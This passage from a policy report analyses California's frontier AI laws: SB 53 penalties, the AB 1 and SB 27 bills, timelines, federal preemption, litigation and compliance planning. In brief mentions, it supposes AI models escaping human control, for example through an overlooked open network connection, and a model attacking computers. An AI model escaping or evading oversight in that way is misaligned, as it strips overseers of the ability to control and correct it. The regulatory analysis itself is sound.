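For a company with revenue of $510 million, just enough to count as large, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, or what it takes in every 17 hours. Other laws have gone higher:

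| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $510 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% |
| New York and Illinois, for a later violation | $3 million | 0.6% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $14 million for 10^26 operations at the earlier prices | 2.7% |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% |

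SB 1047's penalty was narrower than the table suggests, because the violation had to cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

A $1 million penalty would have little effect on the largest companies. Google's parent company had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, which is more than $1 million every two minutes. A lawsuit could still hurt a company of that size by making its internal records public.

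A company can commit several violations at once. If it published no transparency report, skipped a test it had promised in its framework and failed to report an incident, it could owe $3 million. The penalty for a report that is 30 days late is less clear. Some laws count each day as a separate violation, but SB 53 has no such provision, so a court would probably count one violation.

### What the November report and the bills would change

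Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and his outline lists separate sections on compliance and penalties. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office promises "regulatory enforcement powers" but gives no amounts. If AB 1 kept SB 53's $1 million maximum, a rich company might choose to pay the fine rather than admit an evaluator, so the bill's orders may matter more than its fines.

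The November report also recommends letting the state require corrective action, according to Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bills' sponsors. His comments appear in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions to the report. Such an order can cost a company far more than a fine. The company with $510 million in revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. If all of that revenue depended on one model, and the state kept the model off the market for a week while its safeguards were repaired, the company would lose nearly $10 million.

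More companies would also face penalties. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, says the November report recommends classifying a company as a large frontier developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. AB 1 would do this with a $100 million spending test. The company with $200 million in revenue would then be liable for penalties for the first time, and a $1 million penalty would be 0.5% of its revenue.

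Another of the December bills would go further by making developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News. Prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt and would usually have to show that someone was at fault. Fault might be difficult to show if an engineer had simply overlooked an open network connection.

### Calendar

The dates in the last group are possible dates, except for the opening of the session and the change of governor. The Legislature does not have to pass either bill.

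| Status | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in force | Since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large ones also follow a published framework. |
| | Every three months, unless the developer has chosen another reasonable schedule | Large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. |
| | By about 1 January 2027 | Large developers that published a framework when the law took effect complete their first yearly review of it. |
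| Deadlines for state agencies | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | The Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions and recommends changes. |
| | From 1 January 2027, yearly | The Office of Emergency Services reports on incidents, and the Attorney General on whistleblowers' disclosures, without identifying anyone. |
| | By 1 January 2027 | The Government Operations Agency sends the Legislature a plan for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. |
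| | By 1 May 2027 | The same agency publishes criteria for independent verification organizations. |
| | By 1 December 2027 | It completes a second set of duties, almost certainly those on AI auditors. |
| Steps that depend on the Legislature | 4 January 2027 | The session begins in earnest, and Xavier Becerra becomes governor. |
| | 7 January 2027 | Committees can ordinarily begin hearing AB 1 and SB 27. |
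| | Around mid-September 2027 | The Legislature finishes its work for the year. |
| | Around mid-October 2027 | The governor's time to sign or veto bills runs out. |
| | 1 January 2028 | AB 1 and SB 27 take effect, if they pass in 2027 as ordinary bills. |

The CalCompute deadline, from the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, creates no duties for developers.

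AB 1 would change the same definitions that the Department of Technology has to examine in its first review. If the department recommended keeping the threshold at 10^26 operations, opponents of AB 1 would quote it. But the department belongs to the Government Operations Agency, which wrote the November report, so it seems unlikely to disagree openly with the report.

### How soon AB 1 could take effect

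The Legislature has not yet considered SB 27 or AB 1. Under the California constitution, committees cannot act on most bills until the 31st day after introduction, which is 7 January for these two. Each bill must then pass committees and a vote in both houses. The appropriations committees may be an obstacle because they often stop bills that would cost the state money, and evaluators and new staff would be expensive for the state unless developers paid for them.

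There are three ways to pass AB 1, and the date it takes effect depends on which one the Legislature uses:

- As an ordinary bill, it needs a majority in each house. If it passed in 2027, it would take effect on 1 January 2028.
- The governor could call a special session, as AVERI has recommended. The bill would still need only a majority, and would take effect on the 91st day after the session ended. If a special session ended on 31 January 2027, that would be 2 May.
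- As an urgency bill, it needs two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. It would take effect as soon as the governor signed it.

The earliest possible date is therefore in January 2027, but a bill with acknowledged technical problems would have to move extraordinarily fast to meet it. The ordinary route is by far the most likely. Outgoing Governor Gavin Newsom wanted a law within 30 days of 23 November, but that period will end before the session properly begins.

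Becerra has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority", a list that closely matches AB 1. His statement doesn't mention a limit on recursive self-improvement, although he says he will "calibrate further" where the evidence requires it. His pledge therefore supports AB 1 much more than SB 27. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who spoke at SB 27's launch, has urged him to prioritize SB 27 too.

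Mowshowitz hopes and expects that AB 1 will pass in a form similar to its current one. He calls SB 27 much more aggressive and predicts that there will be some very good objections to its main provisions.

### An act of Congress

Federal law overrides, or "preempts", state law where the two conflict or where Congress bars states from regulating a subject. Congress could use preemption to block AB 1, SB 27 and SB 53.

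Congress has considered limiting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a shorter ban. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law.

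SB 27 would almost certainly fall within that ban, since it limits how companies develop models. SB 53's safety frameworks and most of AB 1 probably would too. A rule about how hospitals use AI would probably fall outside it. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an emergency order against a model already on sale, because stopping a finished product isn't obviously regulating its development.

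More recent proposals would leave California free to be stricter. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
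- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others.

If both the SAFE AI Act and AB 1 passed, a company could have federal and state evaluators in the same office.

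None of these proposals, including the June draft, is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Congress is therefore unlikely to preempt state law before AB 1's first hearings, but it could easily do so before the bill takes effect.

### A federal lawsuit

The President can't cancel a state law by executive order. *California AI Compliance Cannot Wait for the Federal Fight* (Driscoll, 2026) explains how President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 tries to pressure states in other ways. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. It also made $21 billion in unspent broadband money depend on whether states keep AI laws that the administration considers onerous, and asked two federal agencies to look for grounds for preemption.

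The Federal Trade Commission was to draft a policy statement on whether its consumer protection law overrides state laws that alter what AI models produce. Such a statement would matter little for SB 53, which doesn't tell companies what their models may say. The Federal Communications Commission was to open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard for AI, which is closer to what SB 53 covers. But an agency can override state law only if Congress has given it authority over the subject, and the commission mainly regulates telephones, broadcasting and broadband. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general called the commission's inquiry "a dangerous overreach".

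According to Driscoll, the task force was still choosing its test cases in June 2026, and no court had accepted the administration's theories. In a December account of the Attorney General's enforcement plans, White mentions no federal challenge to SB 53. The administration can't usefully sue over AB 1 or SB 27 yet, because courts don't rule on bills before they become law.

Two companies or groups with objections of their own have already tested other California AI laws:

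| Case | California law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Bonta* | Large platforms must remove or label deceptive election deepfakes | The judge struck the law down, partly because a federal law protects platforms that host other people's content |
| *xAI v. Bonta* | Developers must publish summaries of their training data | The judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued |

The deepfake ruling is a weak precedent against SB 53, which deals with a developer's own models rather than content that users post. The xAI case is a closer comparison. xAI argued that publishing the summaries would reveal trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. The judge found its trade secret claims too general and thought the law probably applied to commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely. SB 53 should be easier to defend on trade secrets because it lets companies redact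 them.

AB 1's compulsory risk assessments could be more vulnerable. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California held that a state requirement for online companies to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the requirement forced companies to give opinions on a controversial subject. AB 1 would also make companies give opinions about danger. The state would answer that assessing whether a model can hack a power station has little to do with anyone's views on lawful speech.

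### A claim about interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts have concluded that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, is one of the task force's two main theories, and a company could also use it.

California won the most important recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a state ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from elsewhere, so the ban mostly affected farmers in other states. The Supreme Court still rejected their challenge, holding that a state law isn't invalid merely because it has large effects outside the state, as long as it doesn't favor local businesses.

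SB 53 and the December bills don't favor Californian businesses and, if anything, burden them most. A challenger would therefore have to show that the burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. That would be hard to show for SB 53, because publishing documents costs fairly little and Californians would be among the victims of a catastrophe.

SB 27 has a bigger problem. Farmers who disliked the pork law could stop selling in California, but a cap on research would apply to work a company does before it sells anything. For example, if a Seattle company trained its models in Texas and had some customers in San Francisco, California would be limiting the company's work in Texas. The cap might be open to challenge even if the company had its headquarters in California. In 2015 the same federal appeals court struck down part of a California law that made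 sellers living in the state pay artists a royalty on art they sold elsewhere. The pork decision weakened that ruling, but a developer would surely cite it.

The Legislature could reduce the risk by copying the pork law and making compliance with SB 27 a condition of offering a model in California. A company unwilling to accept the cap could then leave the market, but the cap would no longer apply to its research, which is what California wanted to limit.

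An emergency order to stop a model everywhere raises a similar issue, although a court would probably be more sympathetic to the order if the model was attacking Californian computers at the time. If the armed forces were using the model, the federal government would have another objection, because states can't directly regulate federal operations.

### The federal promise to hire auditors

While Congress debates, the White House has obtained voluntary promises from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies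 signed with Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

The promises could put auditors to work a year before AB 1 would ordinarily take effect. But the companies hire their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, whereas the state would assign AB 1's evaluators. AB 1 would also cover every large frontier developer, including any that refused to sign the accord. A company that misses the White House's deadline would not be breaking the law.

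California could enforce part of the accord anyway. If a large developer added a yearly independent audit to its published framework, skipping the audit would violate SB 53.

Voluntary promises don't preempt state law, but they could affect the debate in Sacramento, because companies can argue that they already have auditors and don't need evaluators from the state. By the time the Legislature votes, it may have some evidence of what the federal auditors found.

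### What companies should prepare now

Driscoll says lawyers across the industry have given the same basic advice since the 2025 executive order, which is to comply with the state laws in force. He warns that companies that paused their compliance work because of the order are exposed today. He also expects a program built for California to need only a little more work to meet any federal minimum.

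Much of Driscoll's advice is about keeping records, such as written assurances from suppliers and minutes showing who made a safety decision and what they knew at the time. SB 53 doesn't require those minutes, but they would help a large developer prove that it followed its framework. His advice to document the sources of training data relates to the law in the xAI case, not to SB 53. He also tells companies to settle now who pays if a supplier's AI system breaks a state law.

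SB 53 requires the first three steps below. The later steps are based on the proposals, and a company that takes them now is betting that the proposals will pass.

| Step | Is it required now? |
|---|---|
| Review the safety framework every year, and follow it | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes, for all frontier developers |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for employees | Yes, for large frontier developers |
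| Record the computing power used for each model | Not expressly, but a company needs the figure to know whether SB 53 covers it |
| Have staff on call who can report an incident within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at risk | No. A bet on AB 1 |
| Track spending on frontier AI research separately | No. A bet on AB 1's $100 million test |
| Prepare secure accounts and access rules for evaluators | No. A bet on AB 1 |
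| Practice shutting down every copy of a model | No. A bet on the November report and AB 1 |
| Produce monthly accounts of computing power by purpose | No. A bet on SB 27 |

Large developers need faster incident reporting whether or not California adopts the recommendations, because New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines begin on 1 January 2027. Shutdown drills are useful even if no law requires them.

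For the rest, a company can compare the cost of preparing early (E) with the cost of doing the same work in a hurry after a bill passes (L). If the work has no other use, preparing early makes sense when the chance that the bill passes is greater than:

E ÷ L

Suppose a system for monthly computing accounts costs $600,000 to build at a normal pace and $1 million in a rush. Building it now is worthwhile only if SB 27 has a better than 60% chance of passing with that requirement intact. A company that doubts this could design the system now, which is cheap, and wait for the bill's first committee votes before building it.
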